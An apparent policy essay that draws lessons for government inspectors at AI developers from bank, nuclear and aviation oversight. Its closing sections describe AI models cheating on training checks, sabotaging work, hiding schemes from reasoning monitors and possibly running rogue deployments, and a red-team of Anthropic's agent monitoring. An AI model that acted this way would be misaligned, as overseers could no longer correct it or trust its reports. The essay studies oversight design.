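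They then matched the top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, yet they grew as fast and earned as much. Shareholders may still have given up some returns for the added safety, because in the 2016 results Hirtle and colleagues found that lower risk in the banks' shares came with lower returns. A bank's local rank could also affect its behaviour in ways other than through supervision, for instance by bringing it better customers. All these banks had supervisors, so the study measures the effect of extra hours of supervision, whether on site or elsewhere.

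A much bigger change happened by accident in the 1980s, when the office that supervised savings and loan associations in several states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff quit instead of moving. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of 48 people left, and the two remaining field agents had to supervise almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied these associations, which mainly financed home mortgages, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*.

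Those institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close the insolvent ones. In 1986 the national regulator sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in an earlier version of the paper that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

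Savings and loans in other districts followed the same regulations without taking on the same risk. Kandrac and Schlusche also found no such pattern among similar institutions that had a different supervisor. This largely addresses Manela's concern about the economy, since a local slump would probably have affected those institutions too.

It is the best evidence here that supervision changes what financial firms do. Tarullo cites it as showing that on-site examination makes supervision more effective, but the move to Dallas disrupted almost all supervision of these institutions, on site and remote, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

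### Single inspections and remote checks

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) examined unexpected inspections of Italian banks. The inspected banks were chosen almost at random, so they should not have been much riskier than the others to begin with. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning they no longer expected normal repayment. The researchers conclude that banks tend to hide losses and keep lending to failing firms unless someone checks. Lending fell for a while after the inspections, mainly to weak firms, while more productive firms received more credit.

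Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, studied large inspections of Portuguese banks' loans. The inspections took place in 2012 and 2013, after the country's bail-out, according to Central Banking's *Tough inspections help cut zombie lending, paper finds*. A "zombie" firm survives only because its bank keeps refinancing it. Inspected banks became 20% less likely to refinance such firms, apparently because they had nothing to gain from propping one up once they had to admit the loss.

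In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found that banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. This makes it less likely that the banks were simply responding to the state of the economy, since they would have cut back elsewhere too. This evidence is still weaker than the Italian study's, because inspectors may have chosen sectors where they already expected trouble.

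The sector result also shows the limits of a visit. Inspectors forced the banks to report particular loans honestly but did not make them more careful in general. A permanent team could come back to examine other parts of the business, but it would also have to choose which parts to examine.

Demartis (2026), a European Central Bank working paper, compares on-site inspections with remote reviews at large euro-area banks with commercial property loans between 2020 and 2024. Banks set aside more money against bad loans after both, but the increase lasted after on-site inspections and soon faded after remote reviews. This gives some support to on-site work, although the inspections were also deeper than the reviews. Remote reviews of the same depth might have had the same effect.

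Remote supervision can change what banks report and how they lend. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, studied actions that Brazil's central bank took with the help of its supervisory software. Banks responded by revealing inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and by lending less to weaker firms, much as Italian banks did after an on-site visit.

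None of these studies tests permanent residence, and neither does the research on proximity that Columbia SIPA summarised.

### What examiners knew at Wells Fargo

Government examiners at Wells Fargo had evidence of the bank's sales abuses years before they acted on it. The bank pressed its branch staff to sell each household eight products, and some of them met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. A review by the bank found 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts from January 2009 to September 2016, according to U.S. *Senate Hearing 115-128*.

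The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had assigned supervision staff to Wells Fargo, as its head told senators in *Testimony of Thomas J. Curry* (2016). The examiners probably worked inside the bank much of the time, since the OCC tends to station such teams at large banks. The agency later investigated its own performance in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017).

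Wells Fargo employees could report misconduct to an internal hotline, EthicsLine. From 2005, the bank's board received regular reports in which sales abuses were the largest category of complaint. Examiners were receiving the same reports by early 2010. On 13 January that year, they asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business, about the 700 complaints that staff were manipulating sales to earn bonuses. She said the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The OCC's reviewers found no evidence that examiners demanded an analysis of the risks or looked for the root cause.

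Later that year, the examiners linked the complaints to the bank's sales incentives and noted that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product target. They had also reviewed 14 hotline cases during a fraud examination and found nothing wrong with how the bank handled them. For 2011 they planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level, but their managers replaced it with a 20-day review of how the bank's internal auditors covered pay.

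In 2013 the examiners reviewed whether the bank's branch business treated customers fairly. In a January 2014 letter, they told the bank they had found nothing in the bonus scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. They had reviewed the scheme only "at a high level" and had not tested any of the employees' allegations. By then, the Los Angeles Times had published two articles about the bank's sales practices.

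That month, the bank's executives told examiners about 30 dismissals. The examiners scheduled a review of sales practices for the following year and did not learn until May 2015 that 230 people had been dismissed or resigned. Even that number may have been misleading, because the OCC later alleged that the branch business dismissed between 1,000 and 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct. The OCC ordered major changes in June 2015, a month after the city of Los Angeles sued the bank, and fined the bank $35 million in September 2016.

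The examiners gave their reasons in *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), a report by the Treasury's inspector general. They said they considered sales practices low risk because deposit accounts do not cause banks to fail. Thirty dismissals seemed trivial to them in a company of about 200,000 people. The team was short of staff after the financial crisis, and managers fixed its plans 6 to 18 months ahead. The examiners also trusted the bank's good reputation and found its executives' explanations "reasonable and unrehearsed".

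Some of this is understandable. Leaders of Wells Fargo's branch business played down the problem during the 2015 examinations, as the bank later admitted. The misconduct also harmed customers but did not threaten the bank's survival, which was the examiners' main concern. However, Treasury OIG points out that under the OCC's handbook, examiners could change their plans as risks changed and were supposed to do some testing even in low-risk areas.

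More access would have made little difference in 2010, because the examiners already had the figures and had asked the right executive the right question. They needed time to test her answer and a manager who would insist that they test it. Superiors can also overrule even determined examiners. In an earlier case involving Wells Fargo, some examiners wanted a public order over the bank's money-laundering controls, but senior OCC officials rejected the idea after meeting its chief executive, according to American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’*.

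An AI inspector could fail in the same way by asking about a rise in alarms in a developer's incident log and accepting the answer that the new monitoring software was more sensitive. Inspectors at an AI developer would have one advantage over the Wells Fargo team, because an AI developer does most of its important work at a few sites and keeps detailed electronic records of it. The misconduct at Wells Fargo was spread over thousands of branches, far from the executives whom examiners met.

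### The dispute over American bank supervision

Tarullo supports supervision in principle. Rules cannot directly limit a bank's chance of failure, so they set requirements for things officials can measure, such as how much capital the bank holds against each kind of loan. A bank can follow these rules and still take more risk than regulators intended. For instance, when credit lines of up to a year needed no capital, banks offered many lines of just under a year. More recently, some banks have reportedly offered lines that are formally uncommitted while informally assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report these lines to regulators, so he thinks supervisors need to be inside the bank to notice them.

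He doubts whether supervisors can do this reliably. He accepts that the published studies, taken together, suggest supervision has made banks safer, but he questions whether it is strong enough to deal with a serious weakness at a bank that complies with the rules. He takes the failure of three of the country's 25 largest banks in 2023 as a sign that it is not.

His question matters even more for AI, because the studies mostly measure the average behavior of a group of banks, whereas the case for AI inspectors depends on preventing a few very damaging accidents. Supervision could improve average behavior a good deal without preventing those accidents.

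Tarullo gives several reasons to expect more failures. Few people want less lending when the economy is doing well. In 2006, when the agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks later failed, many after heavy losses on such loans. The work has also grown faster than the staff. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the number of OCC examiners grew by about 27%. Finally, agency leaders try to control examiners with standard procedures, which can discourage the independent judgement that makes supervision useful.

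He also warns against judging supervisors by their failures alone. The public usually learns what supervisors did only after a bank has collapsed, so successful interventions stay secret, and a decision that seemed reasonable at the time can look foolish.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, criticises examiners for dwelling on process, and there is good evidence that they do. Tarullo found that supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had concentrated on how the bank managed its liquidity while its actual liquidity position was getting worse. The OCC similarly concluded that its Wells Fargo team had checked whether the bank's complaints system worked but paid too little attention to what people were complaining about.

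But the Wells Fargo case also weakens the argument for telling examiners to concentrate on financial risk. They neglected the fake accounts partly because deposits posed so little financial risk, and a narrower brief might have made it even easier to ignore the hotline. The better lesson for AI inspectors is to follow up on what a company's controls reveal, even if it falls outside the main categories of risk.

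American bank supervision is shrinking. In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%, and the OCC also lost jobs that year. Tarullo, who cites these reports, thinks the Trump administration has adopted a light-touch policy and that supervision can be expected to fail under it. He argues that supervision also fails periodically under leaders who want it to be strict. As evidence, he points to the problems at the banks that failed in 2023, which had lasted under both Republican and Democratic appointees.

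The experience after the move to Dallas suggests that the cuts could encourage banks to take more risk, although losing 30% of the staff is much less drastic than losing 37 people out of 48. Researchers may eventually be able to measure the effect, but it will be difficult because the agencies are changing other things too. In March 2026, for example, they proposed capital rules that Tarullo considers friendlier to banks than an abandoned 2023 proposal.

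### How to test whether residence helps

A fair test would compare inspectors who work in banks' offices with inspectors who work remotely but have the same skills, working hours and legal rights. There are enough banks for this, and an agency could randomly choose which teams work on site. It could then record which serious weaknesses each group found, how early it found them and whether the banks corrected them. Comparing American banks with British ones, whose supervisors generally work off site, would be much less informative because the two countries differ in many other ways.

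There are too few frontier AI developers for a statistical comparison of this kind, but an agency could test the inspectors. With the agreement of a few senior people at a developer, it could plant harmless problems, such as an unanswered alarm or a failed test missing from a report to management. On-site and remote inspectors would then look for them without knowing what the agency had planted.

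The agency could also record where each real discovery came from. Discoveries that began with an engineer's remark over lunch, or with an informal practice that nobody had written down, would support keeping inspectors on site. If almost all the important discoveries came from logs and documents that a remote inspector could have read, they would be a weak reason for a permanent office.

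## What nuclear resident inspectors and aviation designees show

Outside banking, the American nuclear and aviation industries show ways that close oversight can work or fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its employees at every commercial nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on aircraft manufacturers' engineers, whom it authorises to make safety findings on its behalf.

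### How the resident inspector programme works

Nuclear inspectors used to travel to plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. In June 1974, federal regulators began a two-year trial, stationing two inspectors where they could cover four reactor sites. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and started with 20 sites. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

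Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC put the total at about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

Nuclear resident inspectors get their access from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. The plant's operator must give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. It must also give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and followed the security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The NRC added the comparison with employees after commenters on its draft rule suggested it.

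The standard of access is similar to the one Altman promised embedded evaluators, but a nuclear operator can't negotiate it down in a contract.

On an ordinary day, a resident might read the control room's logbook, watch operators work, walk through part of the plant, observe a repair and check whether the company has fixed problems it recorded earlier. Residents also ask employees about safety concerns and receive their allegations. They work without an escort and sometimes come in at night or weekends. The public can read their findings in quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

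The NRC tries to stop residents from growing too close to the plant. They can stay at one site for at most seven years, must disclose any earlier relationships with its staff, and are supposed to avoid social events that plant employees attend.

Resident inspectors are generalists. The NRC acknowledged in a report to Congress that no inspector is an expert in every technical area, so specialists from its regional offices and headquarters carry out further inspections.

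When inspectors find a problem, the NRC first decides whether it is more than minor. If so, staff estimate how much it reduced the plant's margin of safety and rate it green (very low significance), white, yellow or red, in order of increasing significance. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that the company must correct even minor problems, but that the NRC may take no formal action. Findings above green lead to extra inspections. The NRC also colour-codes statistics that companies report themselves, such as how often important equipment fails, and uses them together with the inspection findings to judge a plant's performance.

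### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which holds the nuclear fuel and its cooling water under high pressure. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining that had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months.

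The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Leaking water usually turns to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. If the acid stays wet, it can corrode up to four inches of steel a year. At Davis-Besse, the water had leaked from cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid.

The residents knew about many of the signs. The reactor began to lose more water in 1998, and after the company repaired a faulty valve in 1999, water was still leaking at more than twice the earlier rate. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the reactor building so often that workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Air filters that had lasted a month sometimes needed changing every day, and in May 1999 they began to collect rust. A laboratory analysis suggested the rust came from a very small steam leak.

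Five consecutive resident inspection reports discussed the leakage that year, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The last one noted that the source of the rust was unknown and that the company planned to look for it during its refuelling shutdown in spring 2000. The task force found no record that the NRC checked how thoroughly the company looked.

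During that shutdown, the company found red-brown acid deposits on the lid. The senior resident inspector knew there were deposits but didn't investigate or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals and expected the company to deal with them. A company official told GAO that he had shown one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rusty deposits. The inspector did not recall it, but said he would not have thought the deposits significant at the time. The company restarted the reactor without finishing the cleaning, although its records showed the work as done.

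A visiting NRC team missed the deposits again in February 2001, while reviewing how the plant fixed its problems. The team chose cases to review from a list of short summaries, and the summary for this case mentioned only a boric acid leak. The full record described about 15 gallons of red-brown material and included pictures.

### Why the residents missed it

The residents had enough access to find the problem, but they did not know what the signs meant. The NRC's certification process did not specifically train inspectors on boric acid corrosion. Some NRC staff knew of tests showing how fast wet acid could destroy steel, but most did not. The regional inspector who oversaw the company's work on the lid in 2000 did not know about the agency's own warnings about boric acid. Residents told the regional office about the leaks, but the information never reached a specialist who might have recognised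 the danger.

The leak also stayed well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, so officials treated it as unimportant. In 2000, the NRC started leaving minor issues out of its inspection reports, and the leak no longer appeared in them. Davis-Besse received only green ratings under the new system until workers found the hole.

Davis-Besse also received less attention because of its good reputation, much as Wells Fargo did. The regional office concentrated on plants with known problems and was slow to fill vacancies at Davis-Besse, which had only one resident inspector for about a year from November 1998. In 1999, inspectors spent 1,422 hours on the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region.

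In 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tubes that Davis-Besse used, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling. The NRC drafted an order to shut the reactor down but then accepted a compromise date in mid-February 2002. The inspection for cracks led workers to the hole.

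The residents were still well placed to ask more questions in spring 2000, which the NRC's task force thought might have revealed the damage two years earlier. But NRC officials told GAO that even if specialists had known about the signs, the agency would have acted only if it considered them a significant safety concern. An AI inspector who noticed something odd in a developer's logs would have the same difficulty if officials wanted proof of danger before sending a specialist.

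The NRC responded by giving inspectors more training and requiring more thorough examinations of reactor lids. After the discovery, it had also found that FirstEnergy put production ahead of safety, for instance by letting the restart schedule decide how much acid workers removed. GAO also wanted the NRC to look for early signs that a company was becoming careless about safety, but the NRC rejected the recommendation because it thought this would involve regulators in managing the plant. GAO replied that the agency could study changes in a company's behaviour without telling managers what to do. GAO's position makes more sense for AI developers, where an inspector may have little to go on except how staff respond to warnings.

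### Fewer inspection hours after 2026

On 25 March 2026, the NRC approved the biggest change to its inspections since 2000. Together with cuts made in 2025 and changes to security inspections, it reduces direct inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two reactors previously received about 2,000 hours a year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, which presents the industry's view, puts the remaining hours at more than 1,200.

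The NRC kept at least two residents at each plant but has not decided whether the next generation of reactors will need any. Residents will also take over some work from regional specialists, and the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) tells staff to train them for it. A team of specialists will do the main engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. The NRC also reviews how a plant fixes its own problems, and a review of this kind missed the deposits at Davis-Besse in 2001. NRC teams of two instead of four will do these reviews, also every three years.

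There is a reasonable case for the cuts. NRC staff found that events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, while unplanned reactor shutdowns had roughly halved. The agency also dropped five of the residents' inspection procedures, which had identified few problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). But a lack of findings is weak evidence of safety on its own, as Davis-Besse's green ratings showed. The changes also depend on residents gaining some of the specialist knowledge that the Davis-Besse residents lacked.

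The NRC is handing some security work to the companies it regulates. It will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028, and operators will then run the drills while NRC staff observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Aviation has divided work in a similar way for decades.

### How the FAA delegates findings

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to find that the design meets thousands of detailed requirements. The agency does not have enough engineers to check them all, so federal law lets it appoint private people, called designees, to do part of the work. An engineering designee might review a test of a wing component and find, on the FAA's behalf, that the component is strong enough. Some designees are consultants manufacturers hire, and others are the manufacturers' own employees. Traditionally,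 the FAA appointed and directly supervised each one.

In 2005, the FAA created a company-wide version, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under an ODA, the company selects and manages a unit of its own staff, while the FAA approves the unit's procedures and oversees it as a whole. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

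The best argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know their aircraft far better than a visiting official could. Delegation should also let the FAA concentrate on new or risky features. US airlines were extremely safe under this system. No passenger died in an accident on one between February 2009 and April 2018, although many other things contributed to that record.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

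Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

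The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 without fully understanding MCAS. During development, Boeing had changed the software so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as originally planned. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

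In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in 2020 that several of Boeing's designees had known about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

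The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's designees, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international panel found signs of undue pressure on members of the unit too. These findings show why the FAA could not assume that its designees would speak up, though they do not prove that pressure caused the silence about the simulator test.

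Boeing also misled the FAA through employees who represented the company. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, the FAA group responsible for pilot training left the software out of its report, and airlines' manuals and training did not mention it. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

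Delegation was only part of the failure. The House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. More government staff would have helped only if their managers had been willing to support them.

### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The Act kept company-wide delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's design unit. At makers of large airliners, it also assigns its own safety advisers to unit members. Companies cannot stop members from talking to the FAA, and supervisors who harass or interfere with them face fines.

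The Act also addresses the FAA's lack of information by requiring manufacturers of large airliners to disclose any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still punish its members through their pay or lay-off ranking. A law can therefore make it safer for employees to speak up without making them independent, because their careers still depend on the company.

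### More inspectors in Boeing's factories

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing workers had removed the panel at the factory to reach damaged rivets and had not put back four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded the removal either, so nobody knew to check the bolts.

The FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factories of Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that June that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. He said it would now combine audits with direct inspection. In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also concluded that the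 FAA had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how workers recorded the removal of parts.

The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX after the two crashes, so its own staff certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft a few months before the accident. By then, a cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing. Having a government official sign instead of the company did little good, because the official arrived after the mistake was made and the mistake was not in the records.

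In September 2025, the FAA returned some of this authority to Boeing, and the two began issuing the certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. The following month, it let Boeing raise 737 MAX production to 42 aircraft a month. If inspectors do spend the time on the factory floor, the FAA may have traded a less useful check for a better one. But the change could also be the start of another gradual return to trusting the company.

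### Which AI proposals resemble each design

Hughes's plan to put public technical staff alongside each developer most closely resembles the nuclear programme. Wills's supervisors and ARI's examiners would also be public officials, though not necessarily resident. None of them would be on a developer's payroll, but all could repeat the failure at Davis-Besse if they had nobody to explain unfamiliar evidence to them.

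The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, whom developers would hire, are more like the consultants among the FAA's designees. They would still be safer from pressure than members of Boeing's unit, because they would not be the developer's employees and could have other clients. The private embedded evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI have no official authority, so neither the nuclear nor the aviation programme is a close match for them.

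The nearest equivalent to Boeing's unit is the internal team that each developer promised in the White House accord. Unlike Boeing's unit, these teams will not make findings for the government. If a future law let officials rely on them to save money, the teams would face the same conflict of interest as Boeing's designees, probably with fewer government experts to check their work.

The two designs could also support each other. A few government generalists could work at each developer, and the law could protect the developer's own safety researchers when they talk to these inspectors, as the 2020 Act does for aviation designees. A central team of specialists could support the generalists at every developer. That team would be most likely to notice that a strange result at one company matched a known failure at another, just as the cracks at Oconee led to the discovery of the hole at Davis-Besse.

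## What inspectors would need to see

A law that placed inspectors inside AI developers would have to specify which systems and records the inspectors could access. It could grant very broad access, as American law does for bank examiners.

### What bank examiners can ask for

The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* lets examiners of national banks make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. They must send the Comptroller of the Currency a full report on the bank's condition. They can also examine the bank's affiliates, where, according to the text the Federal Reserve publishes, they can question directors and employees under oath as well as officers and agents.

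The wording names no particular records, so it did not go out of date when banks moved from ledgers to computers. A law on AI inspectors might have to be more specific to allow inspections without a warrant. It could still use broad categories, such as every system used to train, test, monitor or run a frontier model.

On most days, examiners rely on the bank's regular reports. They go into the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's account seems incomplete. AI inspectors could work similarly, starting with the evidence that the developer's safety staff rely on, or ought to rely on.

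Current AI laws give officials much less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European laws and bills treat models that developers use only internally. California and New York require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Officials do not receive the test data behind the summary and cannot independently check it. Both states also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. In Europe, developers must write a detailed report on a powerful model when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

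A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper argue that this is circular, because officials have to know that a system exists before they can ask about it, and outsiders have no sign of a purely internal one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so officials can find the right company fairly easily, but finding the right model inside it is harder. An inspector with an up-to-date list of the models in use would have a clear advantage.

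### Systems, people and documents

The three sources that Charnock and colleagues recommend for evaluators (infrastructure, staff and documents) would also suit government inspectors.

Infrastructure means the company's working systems, including monitoring software, unreleased models, permission settings and the sandboxes (sealed-off environments) where agents run. With access to these, an inspector can test a safeguard instead of reading about it, for example by setting off a harmless alarm and timing how long it takes to reach a person. Because tests on live systems can disrupt other work, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers label test traffic so that staff can filter out false alerts. The labels would spoil a test of how staff respond unless only a few senior people could see them.

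Staff often know things that nobody has written down, such as which alarms their colleagues have learned to ignore. Inspectors could interview them, watch them demonstrate a procedure, attend meetings and read internal messages. Some employees will withhold information or move awkward discussions to a channel inspectors cannot see. Financial firms face rules against discussing business on personal email and messaging apps, partly so that regulators can obtain the messages later. AI developers could adopt the same rule, although conversations in person would still leave no record.

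Documents include test results, agent logs, incident reports and minutes of decisions. They let an inspector cover many months quickly and choose which systems to test. But the developer wrote most of them, and a report that a safeguard works may be based on a weak test. The developer's lawyers may also object to handing over board minutes or incident reports that a court could later demand.

Suppose a developer's policy requires a person to review every serious alarm. An inspector with access to the alarm queue might find that a software filter discards many alarms before anyone reviews them, and might learn from an engineer that nobody had tested the filter. An inspector who had seen only the policy would have no reason to worry. The example is realistic, since Anthropic has disclosed that it sometimes updates such filters without measuring whether the updated versions miss harmful behaviour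 more often.

### Following one model from planning to an incident

If a developer planned a new coding agent and expected to use it to help build the next model, the inspector's questions would change as the project went on.

| Stage | What an inspector would open | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Compute plan, safety plan and minutes of the decision to start | How large is the run, and what result would make the company stop? |
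| Training | Training environments, scoring rules and alarms raised during the run | Is the model learning to do the work or to cheat? |
| Checkpoint evaluation | Checkpoints, full test results and transcripts | Did a dangerous ability or habit appear along the way? |
| Internal deployment | Agent logs, permission settings and the alarm queue | What can the agent reach, and would anyone notice misuse? |
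| Incident | Original transcripts, incident reports and minutes of the decision to resume | What happened, and has the company removed the cause? |

At the planning stage, the inspector would compare the safety plan with the compute plan, which sets out how many chips the run will use and for how long. If the run ends on a Friday and engineers expect to start using the agent on Monday, the schedule leaves no time for tests. The minutes should also record which results would make the company stop. Managers will find it harder to agree on this after spending a large sum on the run, and an inspector who arrives later may be unable to tell whether they changed the criteria to fit the result.

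The agent practises in training environments, which are simulated tasks with a program that scores each attempt. One environment might award a point when the agent's code passes a set of checks. If the agent can earn the point by changing the checks, it may learn to cheat. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to sabotage other work. An inspector could examine a random sample of environments to see whether they reward cheating.

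Developers do this too, but not perfectly. Anthropic reviews its environments before using them, but it has acknowledged that it has not measured how well the review works and that it trained on some problematic environments. It also disclosed a technical error that made the model's reward depend partly on its private reasoning in 8% of training episodes in one process. This can encourage a model to make its reasoning look good. Inspectors who arrived after the release could find that the model had already learned a bad habit, which standard training does not always remove.

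Checkpoints show how the agent changes over time. During training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo Research's work, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, suggests that a model may also stop writing out its schemes or learn to phrase them innocently. The final version could then look safer than an earlier one, so an inspector would need the results from every checkpoint, including tests that the developer left out of its public report.

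Redwood Research argues that even the best current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An inspector should therefore examine how the developer ran a test as well as the score.

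Once engineers start using the agent, the inspector would examine its permissions and safeguards. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models often have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get, and that some will comply with any request.

Permissions and safeguards also change constantly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. No single change seems large enough to report, but by March the system may be able to do much more. The next quarterly summary would describe the system only in outline. An inspector could read the record of permission changes as they happened and ask who approved them.

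The agent logs and alarm queue help show whether anyone would notice misuse. Misuse could go unnoticed even if a developer monitors nearly all activity. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests in which the Hugging Face attack began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. An inspector would have to ask which activity went unmonitored and how much damage it could do.

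If an inspection comes late, an agent might already have weakened a safeguard or put a flaw in its successor's code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It based this conclusion partly on tests of models that the companies had shared.

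If the coding agent then caused an incident, the developer would have to tell state officials within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California, but both states' laws rely on the company's own account. An inspector would want the original transcripts and a saved copy of the model before anyone deleted or overwrote them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months. The developer may want to use the agent again much sooner, so the inspector would also need to see why managers let it resume work.

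### What METR saw at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's two assessments inside AI developers give some evidence of what this kind of access achieves. In March 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor and restrict Anthropic's internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that the company gave him substantial access and that its staff answered his questions throughout.

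Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses and described them in a 26-page report to Anthropic. The company fixed some of them, including one within a day. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. Rein thought the monitoring would very probably catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not all of them. Anthropic's agents also seemed too limited at the time to exploit the weaknesses without making a serious mistake.

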